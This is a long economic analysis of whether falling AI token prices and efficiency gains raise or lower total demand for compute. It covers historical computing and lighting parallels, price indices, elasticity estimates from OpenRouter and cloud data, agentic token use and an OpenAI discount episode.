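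Computers' share of the economy rose and then fell, even though the price of computation kept falling quickly. On Nordhaus's medians, the price fell by about 52 percent a year between the 1980s and the 1990s, while the share was growing. It fell by about 45 percent a year between the 1990s and 2000 to 2006, by which time the share had peaked at about 1 percent of GDP and begun to decline. By early 2025, before AI spending had much effect on it, the share was about 0.6 percent. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s.

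These shares measure spending. The number of operations that computers perform rose enormously, as the earlier derivation predicts when hardware gets cheaper. Suppose the price of an operation fell a thousandfold between 2000 and 2025. If spending fell from 1 percent of GDP to 0.6 percent, operations grew six-hundredfold relative to GDP. That implies an elasticity of about 0.93, slightly too low for a Jevons effect, which requires an elasticity above 1. If the thousandfold gain had come from better algorithms on unchanged chips, the same elasticity would have cut compute relative to GDP by 40 percent.

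Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, compared prices with spending in 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012, and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. Information technology was a partial exception. Its prices fell and its share rose in every period he examined, though the six product groups within it showed no consistent pattern of elastic demand. He also found that companies readily substitute towards information capital as a whole, but since 2000 perhaps not towards the equipment part of it. The growth was in software and other intellectual property, which suggests that some of the money saved on machines was spent on the software they run.

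The market for rented computing may have changed in the same way. Hull and Sattath cite an estimate of 1.2 for the price elasticity of demand for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, when the service was young. Recent studies give estimates between about 0.5 and 0.94. The studies use different methods and cover general-purpose servers, so the lower estimates only suggest that elasticity has fallen.

Lighting is the historical case that most favours the other side. The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* compares a Babylonian oil lamp, which gave about 0.06 lumens per watt, with a modern light-emitting diode, which gives up to 110. People responded by lighting whole cities. That comparison is about light, which corresponds to tokens, but the Jevons argument is about energy, which corresponds to compute. Between 1920 and 1995, Britain's electric road lamps became about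 20 times more efficient and its road network grew by about half, but the lamps' electricity use still rose thirtyfold. By 1995 Britain was using some 400 times as much electric light per mile of road as in 1920.

Efficiency was only one reason demand for road lighting grew. Electricity also became cheaper, traffic increased, and electric lamps replaced gas. Even so, the case shows that demand can keep growing for 75 years, long after an early observer might have thought the roads bright enough.

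### When a model is good enough

Demand for AI would saturate on tasks that models already do well. If a model can summarise an email accurately, a better one adds little, and a cheaper one doesn't increase the number of emails. Chatbot users on a flat monthly fee already pay nothing extra for each question, so an efficiency gain changes how much they use it only if the company had been limiting them.

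A simple model shows how a Jevons effect can turn into its opposite. Suppose there is a fixed number of tasks that AI can do, each needing the same number of tokens. Some tasks are worth a lot to the user and most are worth little, so that the share worth more than a price p is

exp(−p/m)

where m is the average value of a task. Users hand a task to AI when it is worth more than it costs. The price elasticity of demand then equals p/m. It is high while AI is expensive and falls in step with the price. The table starts from a price of five times the average value, and assumes that sellers pass on all their savings and that the price of compute stays the same.

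| Gain in compute efficiency | Share of tasks given to AI | Tokens used | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 5-fold | 37% | 55 | 11 |
| 10-fold | 61% | 90 | 9.0 |
| 100-fold | 95% | 141 | 1.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 99.5% | 148 | 0.15 |

The last two columns are multiples of the starting level. Token spending is proportional to compute here because the price of compute is fixed. Compute demand rises elevenfold, peaking when the price per task equals the average task's value. After that, token use keeps growing while compute falls, eventually to a seventh of its starting level. Someone who measured demand only during the first fivefold efficiency gain would find a strong Jevons effect and wrongly expect it to continue through the next two-hundredfold gain.

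At the end of January 2025, days after Nadella's post, The Economist called the optimistic case for AI a bet on the level of demand, which the technology's efficiency does not determine. If price keeps companies from adopting AI, they will use it more as models get cheaper. Spending could also grow if better technology keeps raising expectations, as it does in health care. The Economist thought both unlikely at the time, because the Census Bureau had found that only 5 percent of American firms used AI and 7 percent planned to. Many of the others found AI hard to use or irrelevant to their business, and lower prices would not change that.

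Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) also called the idea that demand would grow enough "at best, questionable". Neither article estimated an elasticity, and the adoption figure is out of date. By the summer of 2026, the Census Bureau's measure had passed a fifth of firms. Early 2025 was therefore too soon to call the market saturated, although the growth since then doesn't establish that lower prices brought in the new firms.

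### Labour as a larger market

The table assumes a fixed number of tasks, which optimists reject. Epoch AI argues that AI could take over work now worth about 60 percent of GDP, which amounts to claiming that the list of tasks will keep growing. Economists quoted in Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* say that earlier fast-improving technologies complemented human labour in the economy as a whole, and that AI is the first plausible candidate to replace it. If they are right, the decline in computers' share after 2000 is a poor guide to AI, because personal computers still need people to operate them.

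Recent investment fits this view better than the sceptics'. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, spending on data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. This figure includes buildings and network equipment, so it can't be compared directly with the 1 percent that computer spending reached in 2000. It also reflects the demand companies expect, which may not arrive. Companies expected high demand in 2000 as well.

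But even when machines take over a task entirely, spending on the compute for it can fall to almost nothing. Arithmetic was once paid work. In 1909 the Burroughs company advertised that a clerk on $8 a week needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with its machine. Computers later took over the task completely. Nordhaus calculates that computation has become 73 trillion times cheaper relative to labour since people did it by hand, and the cost of adding up a ledger is now too small to notice.

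Efficiency gains can also offset a large increase in AI use within a few years. Once AI is cheap enough that users give it nearly every task it can do, compute demand is roughly the number of tasks multiplied by the compute each one needs. If efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a little over four years of gains would cancel out a hundredfold increase in the number of tasks. For demand to keep rising, users must keep finding new work for AI, or new tasks must need much more compute than old ones. The latter is plausible, since a system that works for hours on a software project uses far more compute than one that answers a question.

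Both sides expect the compute used for an old, well-served task, such as transcribing meetings, to fall eventually, so tracking such tasks can't show which side is right. A better test would track whole business functions, such as customer support or bookkeeping, and compare spending on AI with spending on wages as AI of a fixed quality gets cheaper. If AI's share of the combined budget rises, AI is replacing labour fast enough to support the optimists. If the share falls while people still do a large part of the work, AI is following the same pattern as computers after 2000.

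The test also needs the price of compute, to convert token spending into compute. Total token spending is a cruder guide to the elasticity. In autumn 2026, reports suggested that it was staying flat while prices fell. That would imply an elasticity of about 1 if nothing else changed, and below 1 if adoption was also growing for reasons other than price.

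## How far AI prices have fallen and where the savings go

To measure how people respond to cheaper AI, researchers first have to choose between the price of a token, a fixed level of capability, a completed task, and running the best model available. Each year, the lowest cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by a factor of roughly five to thirteen, while the cost of running the top-scoring model has at least tripled.

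### The price of a token

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports a 600-fold fall in token prices. OpenAI charged $60 for a million input tokens when it launched GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is about a fourfold fall each year, but it compares the leading model of 2020 with a budget model of 2025. Du finds that budget-model prices halve every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show almost no trend. Part of that contrast arises because Du sorts models into tiers partly by price, so a much cheaper successor to a flagship can land in a lower tier.

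Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only about 7 percent a year, while the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

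Zhu therefore estimates what happened to the price of a token from a model of constant quality. The method is a hedonic regression, which economists also use for computers:

log p = α + β · θ + δ

Here p is a model's posted price, θ is its capability as estimated from test scores, and δ is a separate term for each month. The change in δ is the price change at constant capability:

change in δ = change in average log p − β · (change in average θ)

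Adjusted for capability, AI prices fell by about 40 percent over a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The average log price rose by 0.07, but the gain in capability was worth 0.58, which gives a net change of −0.51. The whole fall came in 2025, and Zhu finds no decline between January and July 2026.

The estimate depends on which tests anchor Zhu's capability scale. Six of them showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the annual fall to about 29 percent, with an interval that includes zero.

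Researchers who track the cheapest model that can reach a given score at each date find much faster declines. Luke Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. They count the tokens the model uses as well as the price of each token. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, an exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for about 0.04 cents. That is a decline of roughly 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

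Prices fall faster when a capability is new. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the report, the cost of achieving a given score falls by an average of 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would mean a 75-fold fall and a fivefold one. A possible explanation, which the report offers but does not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until rivals catch up.

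*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a school mathematics competition. The estimate for a software engineering test was 4.7-fold, but it used only 13 observations and its uncertainty interval included a rise in cost. The paper used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. An older Epoch AI estimate, based only on token prices, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The paper attributes its lower figures partly to counting the tokens each model used, because a newer model can have a lower price per token but use many more tokens.

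The cheapest-model studies show the prices available to a customer who switches supplier whenever a cheaper model can do the job, and few customers do. Zhu cites work by Mert Demirer and colleagues on usage records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Demirer's group found that models of similar capability sell at widely different prices, which could not last if every buyer switched to the cheapest one.

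### The price of a finished task and of the best model

Zhu calculates the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it needs to finish a fixed set of tests. With quality held constant, the data don't establish that this price rose or fell. The evidence is thin because Zhu measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to every earlier month. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

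Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-holding model through a benchmark grew between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, though this estimate rests on only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark. They attribute the rise to the large amount of extra computation needed for small gains at the top. If prices fall tenfold but one more percentage point needs a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. They also find that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per question.

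Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead attributes the rising cost per task to models completing longer tasks. On the longest tasks that a frontier model completes successfully half the time, it costs about 3 percent of what a person would, and that share has not risen. For example, an older model might have done $100 of human work for $3, while a newer one might do $1,000 of work for $30. The cost per task would be ten times higher, but the cost per hour of human work replaced would be the same.

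The table puts the estimates in the same unit.

| What the buyer pays for | Estimate from | What $1 becomes after a year |
|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model | Zhu | $0.93 |
| A token from the average model on sale | Zhu | $1.07 |
| A token at constant capability | Zhu | $0.60 |
| A fixed test score, from the cheapest model | Gundlach and colleagues | $0.10 to $0.20 |
| A fixed test score, from the cheapest model | Emberson and Roodman | $0.08 |
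| A completed task at constant capability | Zhu | No change established |
| The best test score available | Gundlach and colleagues | $3 to $18 |

### How a price can fall without saving compute

These prices are in dollars, but the Jevons argument starts from a saving in compute. A seller can cut prices without saving any compute by accepting a thinner profit margin. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Ara Kharazian credits recent falls in token prices mostly to competition between the largest developers. Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, an American corporate card company that tracks its customers' AI bills. If he is right, each token may need as much compute as before, and every extra token that customers buy adds to total compute use.

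Gundlach and colleagues separate the two causes by looking at open models. Any company can download and run one, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. Among the best-value models, open ones became about 4.6-fold cheaper a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. Chips of a given performance also became about 30 percent cheaper each year. After dividing that out, better algorithms account for roughly a threefold gain a year, which corresponds to A in the earlier derivation. The threefold figure applies only to the best-value models. Across all open models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by only about 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone would explain.

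These figures allow a rough calculation of how thinner margins can imitate a Jevons effect. Let S be the factor by which the computing cost of a task falls, M the further fall in price from thinner margins, and e the market-level elasticity. Demand for chips, counted at a constant price per chip, then changes by

M^e · S^(e−1)

On the mathematics test, the efficiency gain S is about 4.7. The price fell 11.7-fold for all models, so M, the part of the fall due to thinner margins, is about 2.5. If the price elasticity e is 0.8, the efficiency gain alone would cut demand for chips by 27 percent. Thinner margins alone would more than double demand, and the two together would raise it by about 50 percent. Somebody who saw prices fall and chip demand rise would report a Jevons effect, even though the efficiency gain reduced demand. Margins can't shrink forever, so this source of growth will run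 out.

The distinction weakens Du's explanation for the 600-fold fall. Du attributes 103.7 percent of the reduction to a productivity residual, interpreted as software and model design, and −0.9 percent to chips. Du doesn't show how the split was calculated, and a residual contains everything the other terms leave out, including thinner margins. Du's other evidence suggests that margins mattered. Prices fell faster after May 2024, which Du attributes to competition. When DeepSeek priced R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens against $15 for OpenAI's o1, Du took the gap as proof that OpenAI's price reflected market power. If so, closing that gap lowered prices without saving compute.

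Caching can lower the average price of a token even when list prices stay the same. When a model receives text it has already processed, the provider can reuse stored intermediate results and charge less. In one set of coding runs in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90 percent of the tokens but only 27 percent of the cost. In those runs, a cached token cost a tenth as much as a fresh input token, and an output token cost five times as much as a fresh input token.

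Suppose fresh input costs $1 per million tokens. A customer who uses a chatbot, with 80 percent fresh input and 20 percent output, pays an average of $1.80 per million. If the customer switches to agents with the mix in those coding runs, the average falls by four-fifths, to about $0.34, even though no seller has cut prices and no model has become more efficient. Caching uses less compute than processing the same text again, but the stored results take up memory, which PPC Land links to the strong demand for high-bandwidth memory.

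Customers can also lower their average price by routing easy requests to smaller models. This saves compute, but only because the customer has accepted a weaker model. Discounts for large or flexible orders are harder to track because posted prices don't include them.

Zhu finds no fall in list prices at constant capability between January and July 2026, but Freedom Bunker reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 41 percent between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68. Greater use of caching, discounts and cheaper models, along with price cuts in August, may explain the difference, so the 41 percent is a poor measure of how much compute developers saved.

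### Better models and longer answers

Buyers can take an efficiency gain as better quality instead of a lower bill. Zhu's figures suggest that the market mostly offers better quality, since capability improved while the average token price rose slightly. If sellers charge what compute costs them, a customer who switches to a better model at the same token price and buys the same number of tokens uses as much compute as before, a rebound of 100 percent.

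Kharazian thinks most customers do upgrade. He told IT Brew that companies use top models even for simple jobs, despite the usual advice that this is like driving a Ferrari to buy groceries. "People are still buying the Ferrari", he said, because it is getting so cheap. Chris Talevi, the security chief of the software company Domino Data Lab, described the same behaviour as waste. He sees people writing emails with the most expensive models, often because providers make those the default. An employer that starts checking its bills could change the default, so this kind of upgrading is easier to reverse than upgrading for harder work.

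Reasoning models can absorb efficiency savings by thinking for longer. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that this removes a limit that used to restrain demand for computing. Between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres increased their computation by 550 percent while their electricity use rose by only 6 percent. The paper attributes this partly to efficiency and partly to users eventually having enough computing. Wiesner and colleagues expect no such saturation point for reasoning models, because more compute keeps producing better answers. They argue that even if software became 1,000 times more efficient, developers would probably use the gain for deeper reasoning and wider use.

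Their paper argues for this reinvestment but does not measure it. It is right that longer reasoning gives compute a use that older chatbots lacked. But customers will pay for more reasoning only when the improvement is worth the price. On a simple job, extra reasoning would mostly slow the answer, even if it were free.

### Training and experiments

AI developers also use their own models, and they can put compute saved on customers' requests into training. Reinforcement learning makes this easier because a model generates large numbers of attempted answers during training, so a cheaper way to run a model also makes it cheaper to train one. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues warn that costlier inference would slow development.

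Training budgets have grown while the cost of reproducing old models has fallen. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the compute needed to reach a given performance falls threefold a year and compute prices stay the same, a developer could reproduce last year's model for a third of its original cost. A budget that rises 3.5-fold would be about ten times the cost of reproducing that model. This fits Amodei's account of companies spending their savings on smarter models.

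Developers also use compute for research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. But this growth, like the record of overall spending, doesn't show that efficiency gains caused the increase.

### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. Erik Brynjolfsson, Jiaxin Pei and colleagues found that agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times more tokens than chatting or reasoning about code, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026). Most are input tokens, because the agent rereads its earlier work before every step.

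The total therefore grows much faster than the number of steps. If each of n steps adds k tokens to the record, the agent reads

k · (1 + 2 + … + n) = k · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in all. With 50 steps of 2,000 tokens, the finished record is 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has read about 2.55 million. About 96 percent of that is text that it has read before, which the provider can cache.

Extra token use can outweigh a large price cut. Suppose a task uses 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, so it costs 10 cents. If the price falls tenfold, to $1 per million, but the customer switches to an agent that uses thirty times as many tokens, the task costs 30 cents, three times as much. Compute per task also triples if the price fell because each token needs a tenth of the compute, but it rises thirtyfold if the price fell only because sellers accepted thinner margins. Both figures are too high if most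 of the agent's tokens are cached, because cached tokens need less compute.

The customer would pay three times as much only for a better result or for work the chatbot couldn't do. Epoch AI argues that harder tasks often need more steps anyway, so some of the increase comes from the work itself. Total compute also depends on how many tasks people hand over. If the higher cost cut that number to a third, total compute would stay the same even though each task used three times as much.

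By August 2026, agents used about five times as many tokens as people did on OpenRouter, according to figures in Freedom Bunker, and more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. As a rough illustration, if a cached token used a tenth of the compute of any other token and none of people's tokens were cached, agents would use only about a fifth more compute than people.

### Whether agents work at weekends

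Optimists expect agents to use up future savings because, unlike employees, they can work all night and all weekend. The idea attracted more attention in late 2026, after businesses' token spending on Ramp nearly stopped growing. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian and Stevens (2026) tested it by comparing when Ramp's business customers used tokens with when they made card purchases. They reasoned that if agents were doing a growing share of the work without direction, token use would become more even across the week, with a larger share on weekends.

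Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Sunday accounted for 6.5 percent of card transactions. Kharazian and Stevens conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

The comparison is good evidence that these companies do not run large fleets of agents around the clock, but it is a poor measure of autonomy. If work were spread evenly across the week, about 14.3 percent of it would fall on Sunday. If some tokens came from agents that never stopped and the rest followed the card pattern, the Sunday share of 9.8 percent in late 2025 would mean that those agents used about 42 percent of tokens, and the later share would mean that they used none. Companies are unlikely to have switched off two-fifths of their AI use in a year when agents were improving. More likely, the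 early heavy users included many people who worked on Sundays, and companies with ordinary hours have since joined them.

Sunday's share of weekly token use can also fall while Sunday use grows. If weekly use had only doubled over the period, Sunday use would still have risen by about 29 percent.

A reader of Kharazian's newsletter version also objected that customers send most support requests on weekdays, so an agent that answered every request alone would still be busiest from Monday to Friday. The reader suggested that, to identify autonomous work, researchers would need to know who started each session and who acted on the result. Anthropic (2026) also finds that work-related use of its model Claude falls at weekends, but this could reflect either human supervision or work that arrives mainly on weekdays.

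Ramp (2026) uses the share of cached tokens as a different sign of agentic use. This measure would include agents that a person starts on a weekday morning and checks at lunch, which matter as much for compute as agents that run on Sunday. An employee who supervises one agent this year and five the next could use five times as much compute without working longer hours. Compute use per employee would then be limited by how many agents a person can usefully check.

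Cost may also limit how much companies use agents overnight. Kharazian told IT Brew that Ramp bars employees from using frontier models for some recurring overnight tasks, such as preparing a daily news briefing. If prices fell further, a company with such a rule might relax it and spend the savings on more agent work. It might also keep the rule because it decides these tasks don't need a frontier model.

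## How strongly AI use responds to price

The Jevons argument depends on how much AI use rises across the whole market when prices fall, for example because companies let their agents run overnight. For efficiency gains to raise total demand for compute, the market-level price elasticity must exceed 1, assuming sellers pass on their savings and compute is their main cost. Published figures for AI range from close to zero to almost 7, but most of them measure something other than this elasticity, such as how customers choose among suppliers or how fast use grew while prices happened to fall.

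### Why the response is hard to isolate

The quality of AI changes along with its price, so estimates of how strongly use responds to price depend on whether they adjust for quality. Using records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of models as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. The average price that customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, which fits a steady move to better models. Suppose that token use rose a hundredfold over the same period. The elasticity would be 0.67 if calculated from the thousandfold fall, but the growth would look like a response to quality alone if compared with the average price.

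Providers also adjust prices in response to demand. A provider whose servers are full may raise its price or withhold a discount, so high prices coincide with heavy use and customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. If a provider cuts its price on the day it adds a popular feature, customers seem more sensitive than they are. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully eliminate these biases.

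Buyers need time as well. A developer who sees prices halve may take months to build a product that was too expensive before. Economists often describe such delays with an equation like

ln T(t) = a − b · ln p(t) + λ · ln T(t−1)

where T(t) is token use in quarter t, p(t) is the price, a is a constant, b is the short-run elasticity, and λ measures how strongly this quarter's use depends on last quarter's. After a lasting price cut, use keeps rising until the total response reaches b/(1−λ). If b is 0.3 and λ is 0.8, the long-run elasticity is 1.5. A researcher who looked only at the first quarter would find inelastic demand in a market that was heading for a Jevons effect. A temporary discount can mislead in the other direction, because customers may bring work forward to catch the low price.

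### From one product's sales to the whole market

Switching between suppliers is the easiest of these problems to state exactly. Let e_jj be the own-price elasticity of product j. Let e_jk be a cross-elasticity, the percentage rise in sales of product j when the price of a rival product k rises by one percent. For small changes,

change in ln Q_j = −e_jj · (change in ln p_j) + Σ e_jk · (change in ln p_k)

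where Q_j is the quantity of product j sold and the sum runs over all the rivals. If every price falls by one percent, product j gains e_jj percent from its own cut and loses e_jk percent to each rival's cut. Its sales therefore rise by

e_jj − Σ e_jk

percent. The market-level elasticity is the average of this quantity over all products, weighted by how much of each people buy.

For example, suppose that ten similar models compete, each with an own-price elasticity of 1.5 and a cross-elasticity of 0.1 with each of its nine rivals. A developer that cuts its price alone gains revenue. But if an efficient technique spreads to all ten, use rises by only 0.6 percent (1.5 minus nine times 0.1) for each one percent fall in price, and compute demand drops. If the models were complements, as when an agent uses a cheap model for routine steps and an expensive one to check them, a price cut for one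 would raise sales of the other, so the cross-elasticities would be added instead of subtracted.

### What the studies measured

Demirer and colleagues dealt with the quality problem by studying companies that host the same open model at prices that change from day to day. Because the model is identical at every host, model quality can't explain why a host gains customers after cutting its price. Their preferred estimates put the price elasticity of demand for one model at one host just above 1.

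This design includes as much switching between hosts as possible. Customers lose very little by moving to another host of the same model, and OpenRouter can route requests by price automatically. If the own-price elasticity is barely above 1 even here, the market-level elasticity, which excludes customers gained from other hosts, should be well below 1. For example, if the own-price elasticity is 1.1 and two-thirds of the gain comes from rivals, the market-level elasticity would be about 0.37. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run.

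The restriction to the short run matters because daily price differences can't capture the new uses that the optimists are counting on. A company won't start building a customer-service product because one host is 10% cheaper for a day. The same paper has some evidence of such uses. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model took most of their traffic from older versions, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without an immediate loss to other models, which suggests that they attracted new work. Those two models also offered new combinations of speed, ability and price, so their growth can't be attributed to price alone.

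*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk 2026), a New York University thesis, tracked weekly use from August 2025 to February 2026. Developers rarely changed the posted price of an existing model, and such changes made up only about 0.02 percent of the variation in price. Lisk therefore combined 53 models into 20 groups by developer and tier (flagship, balanced or value) and used the average price paid within each group, which gave an own-price elasticity of 0.78. A group's average price can fall when customers switch to a cheaper model within the group, so customers' own choices cause part of the measured price change.

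Lisk's method also requires an assumption about how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter. The elasticity is 0.78 if the whole market is twice the size of observed use, and 1.10 if it is one and a half times the size. Lisk doesn't report a market-level elasticity, but one can be calculated from the coefficients. In a model of this kind, the response to a fall in all of OpenRouter's prices equals the price coefficient (0.211) times the share of the market outside OpenRouter (assumed to be 0.5), or about 0.11. The cross-elasticities then sum to about 0.67 (0.78 minus 0.11), so about six-sevenths of the tokens that a group gains from a price cut come from other groups on the platform.

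The figure of 0.11 is poor evidence against a Jevons effect because Lisk's model includes a separate term for each week, which absorbs any growth common to all products. If cheaper AI had doubled everybody's use at once, the doubling would have appeared in those weekly terms as general market growth. Lisk designed the study to show which products compete with each other, and its results on that are clearer. Customers move between open models, or between proprietary ones, about 15 times as readily as they move from one kind to the other.

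*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) compares models with one another instead of following prices over time. In data covering more than 100 trillion tokens passing through OpenRouter, a model's use was almost unrelated to its effective cost, which takes account of discounts for cached text. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2025), in a post on the study, quotes its conclusion that "even drastic cost differences do not fully shift demand".

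A comparison across models can't show how use of one model would change if its price fell. Expensive models are usually better, and customers pay for the difference, so use would vary little with price across models even if every buyer watched prices closely. Demirer and colleagues also found that buyers were reluctant to switch to cheaper models. Open models cost about 90 percent less than proprietary ones with similar test scores but accounted for under 30 percent of tokens.

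Older estimates of the price elasticity of demand for rented cloud servers range from about 0.5 to 1.2. Cloud servers are a more uniform product than AI and are sold in a more mature market. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang get a figure of 1.42 for AI from a simulated price cut.

| Estimate | What the price comparison uses | Value | Market-level? |
|---|---|---|---|
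| Demirer and colleagues | Daily prices of one model at different hosts | Just above 1 | No, includes switching between hosts |
| Lisk | Weekly average prices of 20 groups of models | 0.78 or 1.10 | No, includes switching between groups |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models with different prices | Near 0 | No, quality differs |
| Cloud-computing studies | Prices of rented servers | 0.5 to 1.2 | Not for AI models |
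| Zhang and Zhang | A simulated price cut | 1.42 | Simulated |

### OpenAI's summer discount

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna with a third model, Sol. From 27 July to 14 August, it sold Terra and Luna at half price on OpenRouter, while Sol stayed at list price. On 30 July, it also cut its list prices by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna, which brought the total reductions to 60 and 90 percent.

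OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the discount with use in the preceding weeks. Terra's tokens rose 5.6-fold and Luna's 13.8-fold, while Sol's rose about 1.1-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the rise in tokens by the logarithm of the fall in price gives an own-price elasticity:

| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the cuts, as a share of the launch price | 0.40 | 0.10 |
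| Tokens, as a multiple | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| Token spending, as a multiple | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Implied own-price elasticity | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The last two rows are slightly inaccurate because the deeper cuts began three days into the discount. Both elasticities exceed 1, but Luna's is much lower even though its price fell further. The response may weaken as the price approaches zero, or the two models may have attracted different customers. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discount began, and new models tend to gain users even without a discount. Sol is an imperfect check on this because some of its customers could have moved to the cheaper models in its family.

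OpenRouter reports that Terra and Luna's share of all its tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent, and that about three-quarters of the gain came from other developers' models. This doesn't establish that most of the new tokens were work taken from rivals. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so rivals can lose share without losing any tokens. If every other model had kept the same volume, Terra and Luna would have had to grow about 12-fold to reach 7.8 percent, which is within the range of their actual growth.

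The volumes suggest that the added use was partly new and partly taken from other models. OpenRouter found that use of other developers' models, except Anthropic's, mostly rose a little during the discount. But the platform was growing very fast in 2026, and use of those models might have grown more without the discount on Terra and Luna. The discount therefore shows that a developer can win a lot of business by cutting its price, but not how much total use would rise if all developers did so.

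OpenRouter also reports that in the six days after the discount, about a third of the customers who had tried the two models still used them, and daily volume was 38 percent higher than during the discount. Prices had not returned to their July level, however. The half-price offer had ended, but OpenAI's separate cuts to its list prices would leave Luna at a fifth of its launch price and Terra at four-fifths.

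A discount, unlike an efficiency gain, doesn't reduce the compute needed per request. So if customers' requests were otherwise similar, the compute used to run Luna also rose almost 14-fold, while customers' spending on it rose by about 40 percent. If the whole price cut had come from a tenfold efficiency gain, compute would have risen by only about 40 percent.

### OpenRouter's falling ratio

Through 2026, analysts increasingly quoted a simpler measure, the growth in tokens divided by the fall in the average price. OpenRouter calculated that this "elasticity" fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the first part of the fourth, according to MarketWatch reporting relayed in *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. From January to November, token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold and token spending 7.6-fold.

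Those two multiples mean that the average price fell to about 17 percent of its January level. The ratio for the whole period is then

ln(44) / ln(44/7.6) ≈ 2.2

This would be the elasticity of demand only if nothing except price had changed. In the earlier derivation, T = k · p^(−e), where k stands for everything else that affects demand. When e is 1, spending grows by the same factor as k. Spending grew 7.6-fold, so demand was elastic only if customers would have increased their use less than 7.6-fold at January's prices. If k grew tenfold, e was about 0.84, and if k grew threefold, e was about 1.5.

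Lisk's data give a rough idea of how fast use was growing before the steepest price falls. Weekly tokens on OpenRouter tripled in the six months to February 2026, when the posted prices of existing models hardly moved. At that pace, use would have grown about sevenfold between January and November, which is almost exactly the growth that would put the elasticity at 1. Some of the growth in Lisk's period was already a response to price, because new and cheaper models arrived then too, but the comparison shows that other causes could easily account for a ratio of 2.2.

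The drop from 5.5 to 1.2 doesn't have to mean that buyers became less responsive to price. Suppose token use doubled every quarter for reasons unrelated to price, while the average price fell by 12 percent, then 35 percent, then 44 percent. The ratio would be 5.4, then 1.6, then 1.2, even though buyers' response to price hadn't changed. The ratio is large when prices hardly move and small when they fall quickly. Prices moved little in early 2026. YipitData's *AI & Software* puts the decline on OpenRouter at about 15 percent by the end of March.

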